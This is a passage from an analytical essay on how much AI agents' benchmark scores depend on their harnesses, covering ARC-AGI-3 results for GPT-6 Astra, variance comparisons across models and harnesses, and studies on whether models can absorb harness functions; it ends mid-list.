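Chollet accepted much of the criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every customer could use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, and thought clear reporting of settings and costs would resolve it.

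### Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize ran Astra itself, on the semi-private games, at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies. The results appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
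| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The familiar scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different harnesses and different effort settings, maximum for the first and high for the second. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, a difference of 35.9 points. At high effort in both, the difference is 45.1 points.

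Reasoning effort strongly affects Astra's score in the Standard harness but barely affects it in the Provider Adapter. With no reasoning effort in the adapter, Astra scored 34 points more than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. This is surprising if the adapter helps mainly by preserving hidden reasoning, since a model set to do none should have little to preserve. Compaction, or some other difference in how the history reaches the model, may account for more of the gain than the name "retained reasoning" suggests. Testing each feature separately would help settle this.

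Another odd result is in the Standard column, where Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

Among the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster in the adapter. The maximum-effort run in the adapter still cost about $315 per game, assuming Astra played each of the 55 games once, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

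Astra did, however, use fewer actions than people. At maximum effort in the adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

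### Two models, two harnesses

OpenAI's launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness, with changes that did not specifically target the test. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the comparison changed the model and the harness at once. Separating the two requires four cells:

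| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% on semi-private games; 13.3% on public games | 38.3% on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% on semi-private games | 98.6% on semi-private games |

On the semi-private games, replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness added 54.9 points, and changing Astra's harness added 35.9. Sol gained 25 points from a similar harness change on the public games. Both the model and the harness therefore contributed substantially to the 98.6% score.

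The model and the harness have no single true share of the rise from 7.8% to 98.6%, because each one's share depends on which is changed first. Calculating the shares also requires Sol's score in the richer harness on the semi-private games, which is missing. If that harness multiplied Sol's score by the same factor as on the public games, the score would be about 22%. The whole rise is about 91 points. If the model is changed first, the harness adds 36 of those points, or 40% of the rise. If the harness is changed first, it adds only about 15 points, or 16%. The estimate for Sol is rough, but the discrepancy doesn't depend on its exact value. The harness added more to Astra's score because Astra made better use of its own history than Sol did.

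### The Standard harness as a requirement for AGI

ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. The harness supplies all the information a player needs, and the model only has to judge what is worth writing down, which is itself a useful ability. A shared interface also means that no developer can win a comparison by having better software around its model.

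OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation grows too long, and that ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. On this view, the Standard harness tests a model in conditions it was not trained for, and the resulting failures come from the harness rather than the model. The human test gives OpenAI some support, because the testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next and did not have to work from a note alone. In this respect, the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions under which people set the baseline.

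The adapter carries forward what Astra itself worked out in that game, so the objection that a designer supplied the intelligence is weak here. A proponent of the single-learner view can therefore credit the 98.6% to one model. An advocate of the assembled view can point out that the same model scored more than a third lower when the software discarded its work.

*From Checklists to Clusters* would count a collapse without support as a sign that the performance had depended on the support. Astra did not collapse in the Standard harness. It scored 62.7%, which is higher than OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester, and that estimate is for the easier public games.

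Sutton and Javed make the stronger single-learner objection, that nothing in the weights changes. ARC-AGI-3 has little bearing on it. Astra does learn in an ordinary sense, since it discovers the rules of a game and applies them in later levels. But people typically spent about seven minutes on an attempt, and a harness that carries notes through one game does not test what an agent keeps for the next. An agent could therefore get a perfect score and still fail completely at Patel's six-month job.

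It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games are to recent models. Chollet's formula for intelligence divides by both priors and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions, which are a measure of experience. If a developer trained a model on thousands of similar games, the model would need fewer actions because it would start with more of the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier tests, because Gemini 3 used their colour code in its reasoning even though the prompt never mentioned it.

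The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the new format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results don't show that Anthropic trained on such games. The same question applies to Astra, which appeared even later, and testing it on private games would be more informative than another point on the leaderboard.

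ARC Prize considers Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call it AGI. TNW reports that Knoop wrote "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

### Notes and tools that Astra wrote

Recordings of Astra's games show that it invented a compact notation for each one. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Other notes matched each control to its coordinates, or recorded the turn, the player's position and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but less precisely. A dense notation is especially useful in the Standard harness, where a model may lose anything it leaves out of its notes.

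ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model write and run its own code in a sandbox. Astra made new tools for each game, including programs to read the board, simulate the rules and search for a sequence of moves. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding a path, then added one for combat, one for moving guards and one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

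This partly answers a doubt about Qian and colleagues' experiment, in which models built harnesses with 195 solved questions to practise on. Astra had no solved examples and got its feedback from the game, by predicting the result of a move and checking. Feedback is slower in some other work, such as accounting, where a person can't find out in one step whether a tax return was right.

The PRO-LONG runs show that a model can build part of its own harness for an unfamiliar task. They provide less evidence about how much the tools contribute, because Astra already scored nearly 100% on the semi-private games without tools. ARC Prize treats the runs as the joint work of the model and its tools, and notes that the human testers could not run code and had no scratch pad.

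### Later results

Other models soon reached similar scores. By 22 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The list does not give the harness for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run. The other top scores may well come from comparable settings, and if so, they should be compared with Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%.

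Not all models score high on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were within about two points of each other on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.44% and Inkling scored 2.55%. Two models can be almost equally good at finding a rule in a fixed puzzle but differ enormously when they have to explore, although some of this gap might come from their harnesses.

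TNW reports that Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. Under Chollet's distinction, how much this result counts as evidence of general ability depends on whether Nvidia built the harness for these games.

Progress has been slower in the ARC Prize competition, where entries run for up to nine hours without network access and so cannot call a model like Astra. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports an official score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. It argues that perception limits performance more than planning does, whereas *ARC-AGI-3* had dismissed perception as the obstacle for leading models. Both could be right, since a small offline system may struggle to pick out objects that a much larger model recognises easily.

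ARC Prize's ideas for what its next test should measure include open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build better versions of itself. Either would be difficult to score the way ARC-AGI-3 is scored, because ten members of the public could not set a baseline in a 90-minute session. In late November, ARC Prize's results list still covered only its first three tests.

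## How much of an agent's performance comes from its harness

Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from one model on one test. Other researchers have run several models in several harnesses on the same tasks, and their results seem to contradict each other. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which harnesses accounted for about 30 times as much of the variation in scores as models did. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), the models' reasoning ability explained about 28 times as much variation as the harness did.

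Both results can be right, because the answer depends on which models and harnesses the researchers decide to compare.

### Dividing the differences among model, harness and interaction

Suppose two models, A and B, take the same test in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Average | 45 | 70 | 57.5 |

Variance measures how widely numbers spread. It is the average of their squared distances from their mean. The variance of the four scores is 218.75, which divides into three parts:

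1. Model: the two models' averages, 50 and 65, each lie 7.5 points from the overall average of 57.5. The variance is 7.5², or 56.25.
2. Harness: the two harnesses' averages, 45 and 70, each lie 12.5 points from 57.5. The variance is 12.5², or 156.25.
3. Interaction: if harness 2 helped both models equally, A would score 57.5 − 7.5 − 12.5 = 37.5 in harness 1. It actually scores 40. Each of the four scores differs from this kind of prediction by 2.5 points, so the variance is 2.5², or 6.25.

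The harness therefore accounts for 71% of the variance, the model for 26% and the interaction between them for 3%. The interaction exists because harness 2 adds 30 points to model B's score but only 20 to model A's.

Adding a weak model, C, that scores 10 in harness 1 and 20 in harness 2 raises the model variance to about 439, lowers the harness variance to 100 and brings the interaction to about 17. The harness share drops from 71% to 18%, although A, B and the harnesses haven't changed. Someone choosing between A and B should think mainly about the harness, while someone still using C should get a better model first.

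These percentages are shares of the variance, so they measure how much difference a choice makes among the candidates in a study, not what fraction of an agent's ability comes from its harness. If every harness in a study lets the model run code, running code contributes nothing to the variance, even if every agent would score zero without it.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

Zhang and colleagues argue that when leading models have similar ability, the choice of harness often affects performance on long tasks at least as much as the choice of model. They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis. If it is right, readers of a leaderboard that lists only model names may credit a model with an improvement that came from its harness.

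They base part of their case on control theory, the engineering of systems that correct themselves, such as thermostats. Because a model has no memory between calls, the harness has to close the loop. They identify three things that determine whether a long job succeeds:

- whether each step tends to bring the job closer to its goal;
- how quickly relevant information drops out of the context;
- how many steps pass between the detection of an error and the arrival of a correction at the model.

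Zhang and colleagues treat all three as properties of the harness. They claim that a better model makes fewer errors but cannot improve the response to an error once it happens. This goes too far, because progress towards the goal depends on the model's action at each step. In the same harness, a model that understands an error message will recover sooner than one that misreads it.

Their experiment used three models, each of which attempted 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. The minimal harness kept adding to the history and never retried a failed tool. The improved harness summarised older steps, retrieved relevant ones and retried failed tools. The full harness also checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

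| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the harness variance was 7.8 times the model variance. They calculated the variance across harnesses for each model and averaged the results, then did the same across models for each harness. Wang and colleagues prove in their medical study that this method includes the interaction between model and harness in both averages. Without it, the variance is 0.56 for the model, 16.67 for the harness and 1.81 for the interaction, so the harness variance in this grid is about 30 times the model variance rather than 7.8 times.

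However, the design made a large ratio likely. Zhang and colleagues chose these models because they scored within 0.8 points of one another on a coding leaderboard, which left little room for model variance. Without the deliberately poor minimal harness, the harness variance falls to 6.7 and the model variance to 0.35, which is still a ratio of about 19.

The grid also contains six reversals, where one model beats another in one harness but loses to it in a different one. Zhang and colleagues take these as evidence that model rankings depend on the harness. But three of the six involve a lead of half a point, which is the difference made by one task in one of the two runs.

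A more serious problem is that the thesis applies only to comparable models. Zhang and colleagues define models as comparable when the gap in their abilities is too small for model variance to dominate automatically. If an experiment found that models mattered more than harnesses, a defender could always reply that the models were not comparable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is informal and relies on leaderboards whose scores already mix models with harnesses. The thesis is useful advice for someone choosing among a few similar models, but it offers little evidence of how much models matter in general.

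### The opposite result, from AI scientists

Ríos-García and colleagues tested agents over more than 25,000 runs in Corral, a set of simulated scientific environments. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The researchers used quizzes to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each field, then fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the field and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

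This design nearly reverses the previous one, with three very different models but only two harnesses, both simple loops. The models were the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. One harness used ReAct, a format in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and the other used structured tool calls. The 1.5% measures the difference between these two loops. It doesn't measure the effect of adding a memory, a checker or a search through possible plans, so it can't support the researchers' broader conclusion that work on harnesses alone will not fix the agents' reasoning.

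A second experiment supports that conclusion better. Ríos-García and colleagues added steps from an earlier successful run to the context of a new one. In workflow tasks, such as predicting a material's properties with machine learning, one or two good steps raised the success rate. In tasks that required agents to test hypotheses or plan a chemical synthesis, the added steps helped only when they contained nearly the whole solution, so most of the solution came from the earlier run. At least for these models, help supplied through the context did little to make up for weak reasoning.

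In 68% of runs, the agents also ignored evidence they had gathered, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels. A harness could force an agent to reread its evidence before answering, but neither harness in this study did.

### Different tests, different shares

A much larger experiment comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, where a different group of Zhang and colleagues analysed 52,168 runs. The core of it paired four models with four general-purpose harnesses on four tests, with four attempts at each task. (Two further tests used three of the models.) The average scores in their paper imply the following shares of variance:

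| Test | Kind of work | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench | customer services over several exchanges | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | command-line jobs | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45 | software repair | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench | planning with a long context | 9% | 67% | 23% |

The models and harnesses are the same in every row, so the choice of test alone can move the harness share from 3% to 67%. The interaction column includes some chance variation between runs, but its values are too large to ignore. On SWE-bench-45, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36% to 31% in the Codex harness but lost by 32% to 63% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Neither result shows which model is better at software repair, because each score measures a model and a harness together.

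The most extreme case was on LOCA-Bench, where MiniMax scored 87.0 in Codex and 12.7 in a harness called Pi. Its Codex score was higher than that of OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.5, which scored 76.0 in Codex at a very high reasoning setting.

In a medical study, Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of work, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in performance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and chance differences between runs for 18%. Those chance differences are a reason to be cautious about studies that run each model-harness pair only once.

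Wang and colleagues' results also depend on which models are included, as in the example of model C. One of their tests asks the agent to find a fact, such as a dose, in a patient history too long for the context window. On this test, the harness variance was 0.64 times the model variance across all five models, but 1.45 times across the three models featured in their main results, so leaving out two models changed which factor mattered more.

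### Lost answers and rejected calls

A large harness effect can mean that a good harness adds an ability or that a bad one hinders the model. Average scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but records of the runs sometimes can.

In ClawMark, a test of office work that extends over several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70.4 in OpenCode and 12.0 in Codex. MiniMax scored 58.5 in Codex, so Codex was suited to the job. Kimi's runs all ended normally, so crashes don't explain its low score. Researchers in Shanghai looked for steps where Kimi's reasoning described an action but its output contained none, and found them in only 6.75% of the Codex runs, far too few to explain the difference. Something about the pairing of Kimi and Codex failed, and the cause remains unknown. The 58-point difference is hard to describe as general ability that OpenCode added.

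Wang and colleagues found that the harnesses they tested differed mainly in whether the agent delivered an answer. On two of their tests, the share of runs with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, scores usually varied by only 2 to 6 points. One harness, ZeroClaw, reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 clinical calculation runs with the model Qwen3.6.

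A harness with a poor interface can also waste tokens. Wang and colleagues built a harness whose features they could switch off one at a time. In one version, the model had to search for a tool and then use a separate command to run it. Qwen3.6 found the tools but called them directly by name, and the harness rejected the calls. This happened in 95 of 96 calculation runs and tripled token use, although the score stayed the same.

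Sometimes the best way to improve a harness is to remove parts of it, so a large effect from the harness is not evidence that agents need elaborate ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

But on long tasks, an agent can depend on its harness to shorten the history, which is called compaction. Wang and colleagues switched compaction off and limited each request to about 65,000 tokens. On tasks in which the agent worked through hospital and insurance websites, the history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 runs with Qwen3.6, and the score fell from 0.44 to 0.05.

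The effect of planning support depended on the model. Without a stored plan in its context, GPT-OSS-120B stopped working on the website tasks much earlier, after a median of 63 turns instead of 176.5, and its score fell from 0.18 to almost zero. Qwen3.6 scored the same on these tasks with or without the plan, because the feature supplied a planning ability that it already had and GPT-OSS-120B lacked.

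### Whether stronger models benefit less

If harnesses mainly compensate for models' weaknesses, their effect should shrink as models improve. Jason Starace predicted this before collecting data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which compared three harnesses across five models. GAIA tests general assistants with questions, many of which require web searches and files. The first harness was a simple ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

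The biggest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels, where it scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% in the three-role harness. That 28-point difference excludes attempts that ended because of a fault in Anthropic's software interface. Counting those attempts as failures reduces it to 14 points. Neither figure is ideal, because the fault mostly affected the two more structured harnesses, and the questions that triggered it may not have been typical.

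The harnesses also had different tools. The simple loop had a web browser but no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. Opus scored almost the same in those two. Tools are part of a harness, so the 28 points are still a harness effect, but they may have little to do with planning or dividing the work into roles. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, contrary to the original plan. A harness that makes a model plan may help more when the model can't reason at length.

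The prediction about stronger models held on the easier level only. These are the differences between the best and worst harness for Anthropic's three models, after excluding the faulty attempts:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 (weakest) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier level | 25 points | 13 points | 3 points |
| Harder level | 26 points | 22 points | 28 points |

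The score of GPT-5.5, another leading model, varied by only 4 points on the easier level and 6 on the harder one, so changing the harness does not always help a strong model much on hard questions.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent, using ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. Mini-SWE-agent is a harness with a core of about 100 lines of code, and it lets the model do little more than run commands. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 percentage points (18 tasks) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points (8 tasks) with the strongest. These task counts are small, so the decline is suggestive rather than conclusive.

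Among the DeepSeek models, by contrast, OpenCode made little difference to the early DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and made almost no difference to the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that weak models cannot use a complex harness and strong models often do not need one.

Their comparison of older scores from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard shows a similar decline. OpenHands, the fuller harness, beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet.

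Measuring a harness's gains in percentage points can exaggerate a decline like this. Suppose a harness triples an agent's odds of success, the ratio of successes to failures. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would rise to 14%, one at 50% to 75%, and one at 95% to 98%. The gains are 9, 25 and 3 points, even though the odds triple each time. In the leaderboard scores, however, the effect on the odds also declined. OpenHands multiplied them by 1.77 with the older Claude model and by 1.28 with the newer one.

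SWE-bench Verified is a poor basis for a general conclusion, though. In 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation Epoch AI both judged it flawed. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training and that some of its checks rejected correct solutions. If a model remembers a solution, even the best harness will help little. The near-tie on SWE-bench Pro is therefore better evidence that a very small harness can be enough for bug repair.

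The pattern reversed on larger projects. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a working program and must write an equivalent one from scratch, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Results on GitTaskBench, where agents use existing code to complete varied practical tasks, had similar turning points within each model family.

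Hu and colleagues then added features to mini-SWE-agent and ran the strongest model of each family on all 200 ProgramBench tasks:

| Change to mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, finding and editing files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Sub-agents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compaction | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All features together | +7.37 | +6.21 |
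| Claude Code instead | +9.45 | +7.62 |

Compaction saved the website runs in Wang and colleagues' medical study but lowered scores in ProgramBench. This may be because, without compaction, the medical study's runs would have ended early, while ProgramBench agents would have kept a more complete history. An agent in ProgramBench may need an exact requirement from that history hundreds of steps later.

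The added features also changed how the agents investigated the original program. In one task, an agent in mini-SWE-agent tried the program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the features, it tried the program 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, it stopped after 3 trials without the features but made 45 with them, and it passed 75% of the tests instead of 62%.

Like Starace, Hu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode. They also cut the ProgramBench limit from 1,000 steps to 300, which may favour a harness that uses steps efficiently. Both studies might therefore overstate how much a harness helps models as people normally use them.

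A harness tends to matter less for a given kind of task once models can complete most such tasks in a simple loop. This seems to be true of bug repair and, for Opus, of GAIA's easier questions. On harder tasks, a stronger model can gain more from a harness than a weaker one, and Astra's larger gain on ARC-AGI-3 fits this pattern. It is therefore wrong, or at least premature, to claim that harnesses generally matter less as models improve.

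If this account is right, OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench should shrink with later models, as it did on bug repair. If the advantage instead keeps growing until simple harnesses are far behind on most kinds of work, the assembled view will have much stronger support.

### From higher scores to general ability

To support the assembled view's claim about general ability, a harness would have to produce large improvements across many unrelated kinds of work, including work its designers had not prepared it for.

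The controlled studies offer little evidence that any one harness is best across tasks and models. In the Shanghai experiment, Kimi scored 54.0 in Codex and 27.7 in OpenCode on LOCA-Bench, but 10.6 in Codex and 48.9 in OpenCode on SWE-bench-45. Wang and colleagues found no harness that was best across models and medical tasks.

Hu and colleagues' results are a more direct warning, because part of their best feature's value came from people who understood the task in advance, as Chollet's objection would predict. The biggest gain from any single feature came from sub-agents that the researchers had designed for ProgramBench's kind of work, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's. General-purpose software sub-agents for requirements, design, coding, testing and repair lowered both models' scores.

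Some evidence suggests, however, that a general-purpose harness can be a good choice for many kinds of work. The Shanghai researchers rated each harness by how close it came to the best score for each model, counting only runs that ended properly. OpenCode ranked first, averaging 87 out of 100 across three models and six tests, and it stayed first when they left out any one model or test. But this rating only compares harnesses with one another, so a high score does not mean that the agent can do the work. In OpenCode, MiniMax solved 63% of the SWE-bench-45 tasks and Qwen3.6 solved 22%.

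## Whether models can absorb what their harnesses do

Absorption means training a model to do by itself what a harness used to do for it. In the medical tests, Qwen3.6 did not need the stored plan that GPT-OSS-120B depended on, apparently because training had taught it to plan. Developers can also train models to do this deliberately.

The two views of AGI lead to different predictions about whether models can absorb what their harnesses do. If training can move all of a harness's useful work into the weights, the software around today's models is a temporary step toward a single system. Otherwise, some of that software will remain part of the capability however good the model becomes.

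### The bitter lesson

The expectation that models will absorb their harnesses goes back to Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on 70 years of AI research. Sutton argued that methods built on human knowledge helped at first, but that general methods that could use ever more computation later overtook them. In chess, massive search won out over methods built on human knowledge in 1997, and in speech recognition, statistical methods won out over those built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. A harness with a hand-written planning routine and a checklist of common errors also relies on human knowledge, so more general methods may overtake it too.

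But the essay names two methods that scale with computation, learning and search. Absorption is a kind of learning, while a loop that generates attempts, checks them and tries again, like the Olympiad pipeline, is a kind of search. The essay therefore gives a good reason to expect hand-written rules about particular tasks to disappear, but not to expect loops to disappear. The methods that succeeded in Go combined search with a learned estimate of which positions were good.

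### From a prompt to a trained habit

Step-by-step reasoning is the most familiar case of absorption. It began as a prompt, and in 2023 Davidson and colleagues still listed it as a technique that users add to a finished model. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models such as OpenAI's o1 to reason step by step without that prompt. This training rewards correct final answers, so it makes the kinds of reasoning that lead to them more likely.

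Reasoning models are trained to work step by step without being told to, but they still write out the steps, often over thousands of tokens, and build on what they have written.

Models have also partly absorbed compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. OpenAI reported that the model had worked on some internal tasks for more than 24 hours. Training improved the model's part in compaction, but the harness, Codex, still starts the process when a session approaches the context limit and provides the fresh context window.

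### A search that one short pass cannot reproduce

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, asked whether a harness can do anything that a model of the same kind could never learn to do alone. Their example task is to decide whether a network of points joined by one-way links contains a route from a start, *s*, to a target, *t*. The points represent stages of reasoning and the links represent valid steps, so a route represents a complete argument.

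Suppose a network has five points, *s*, *a*, *b*, *c* and *t*, and the four links *s*→*a*, *s*→*b*, *a*→*c* and *c*→*t*. The model can only output whether one point links directly to another, which amounts to looking up a cell in a 5 × 5 table. The harness runs a breadth-first search by keeping a list of the points it has reached and querying the model about links from the newest points to those not yet on the list.

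1. From *s*, the harness asks about *a*, *b*, *c* and *t*. The model answers yes, yes, no and no, so *a* and *b* join the list.
2. From *a* and *b*, it asks about *c* and *t*, which takes four questions. Only *a*→*c* exists, so *c* joins the list.
3. From *c*, it asks about *t*. The answer is yes, so a route exists.

The search took nine questions. Without the link *c*→*t*, the ninth answer would have been no, and the harness would have reported that there was no route. The search takes at most *N*² questions for a network of *N* points, and it stores only a few bits per point.

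A model without the harness has to read the whole table and answer directly. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources they require, makes it possible to say what such a model cannot do. Each class in this list contains the ones above it:

- AC⁰ covers what circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute if the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and the number of gates grows only moderately. Looking up one link is in AC⁰.
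- TC⁰ adds gates that can count, for example to detect whether most of their inputs are 1. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute nothing outside TC⁰ in one pass.
- L covers problems that a program can solve with very little working memory, enough to store a few positions in the input.
- NL allows the same program to guess, and counts it as successful if some series of guesses works. Route-finding is in NL, because a program can guess the next point and remember only where it is.
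- P covers problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Breadth-first search meets this standard.

Route-finding is also one of the hardest problems in NL: with simple additions, a circuit that solves it could solve any other problem in the class. If a TC⁰ circuit could solve every route-finding problem, all of NL would lie inside TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe it does not, but nobody has proved this. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer can solve every route-finding problem in one pass, however much training it gets.

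A little reasoning before the answer does not help. Suppose a model reads 1,023 bits and may write 10 symbols, each a 0 or a 1. It can produce only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, transcripts, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel with two extra layers. This argument works if the transcript grows by a constant number of tokens each time the input doubles in length. A transcript as long as the input would have 2¹⁰²³ possible versions, too many to check, so the proof no longer applies.

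The theorem concerns all input networks as they grow without limit, so a particular model might still handle every network that anyone cares about. It also doesn't cover the long reasoning that current models do. Earlier theoretical work that Gai and colleagues cite found that long written reasoning lets a transformer compute more, and can let it run standard algorithms such as graph search.

The model also contributes very little in this example, since ordinary code could read the table instead. The ability to find routes comes from a search procedure that a person wrote. An advocate of the assembled view can fairly credit the whole system with that ability, but Chollet could again ask whose intelligence is at work.

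### Students that copy a search

Gai and colleagues also tested absorption in practice. They trained small models (about 680,000 parameters) to write correctly nested brackets and to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Harnesses that could backtrack or search improved the models' results. They then trained "students" of the same size on transcripts of these searches. Students that started from scratch did worse than the original models, while those that started from the original models' weights scored about the same. Training on twenty times as many transcripts barely helped.

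Larger students did better. In Sokoban, the largest ones outperformed the backtracking harness. With A*, a search that explores the most promising position first, the harness's lead shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the students grew.

Longer reasoning also helped on another task, arithmetic in which each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 11. For example, (3 + 5) × 4 becomes 8 × 4 and then 10, because 32 leaves a remainder of 10. The test expressions had 20 operations, and the researchers varied how many of the 20 steps a model learned to write out. The harness drew 16 candidates for each next step and kept a correct one, using a perfect checker, which is rare outside arithmetic. Models that wrote out only a few steps did far worse alone than in the harness, but a model that wrote out 19 or 20 matched the harness on its own.

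The most realistic experiment used competition mathematics and Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The harness arranged calls to the model in a tree. In the largest version, 64 calls each proposed a solution, 16 more each combined four of those into a new one, 4 more did the same with the results, and a last call wrote the final answer. These 85 calls raised accuracy from about 31% to 43.6%. Student models of the same size had to write out a whole tree's work in a single response. Their accuracy levelled off near 36% and collapsed when the trees were three levels deep. Training more of the model's parameters added only 2.2 points, while a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the harness.

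This last result is weaker evidence of absorption than it looks, because larger models are usually better at mathematics anyway. Gai and colleagues also switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, though using that mode would have been the obvious way for a small model to work for longer.

They also found a practical obstacle. With QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model built for Olympiad proofs, trees of five to seven calls gave no clear improvement. A tree of 40 calls did improve results, but its transcript ran to about 1.4 million tokens, too long for the model to copy within its 262,000-token context window.

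### Training with a harness and testing without it

Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, were more optimistic. They worked with Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and had it learn from its own answers instead of copying transcripts. For mathematics, each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a problem without help.
2. The same model, now inside the harness, reads the reference solution and writes a short plan.
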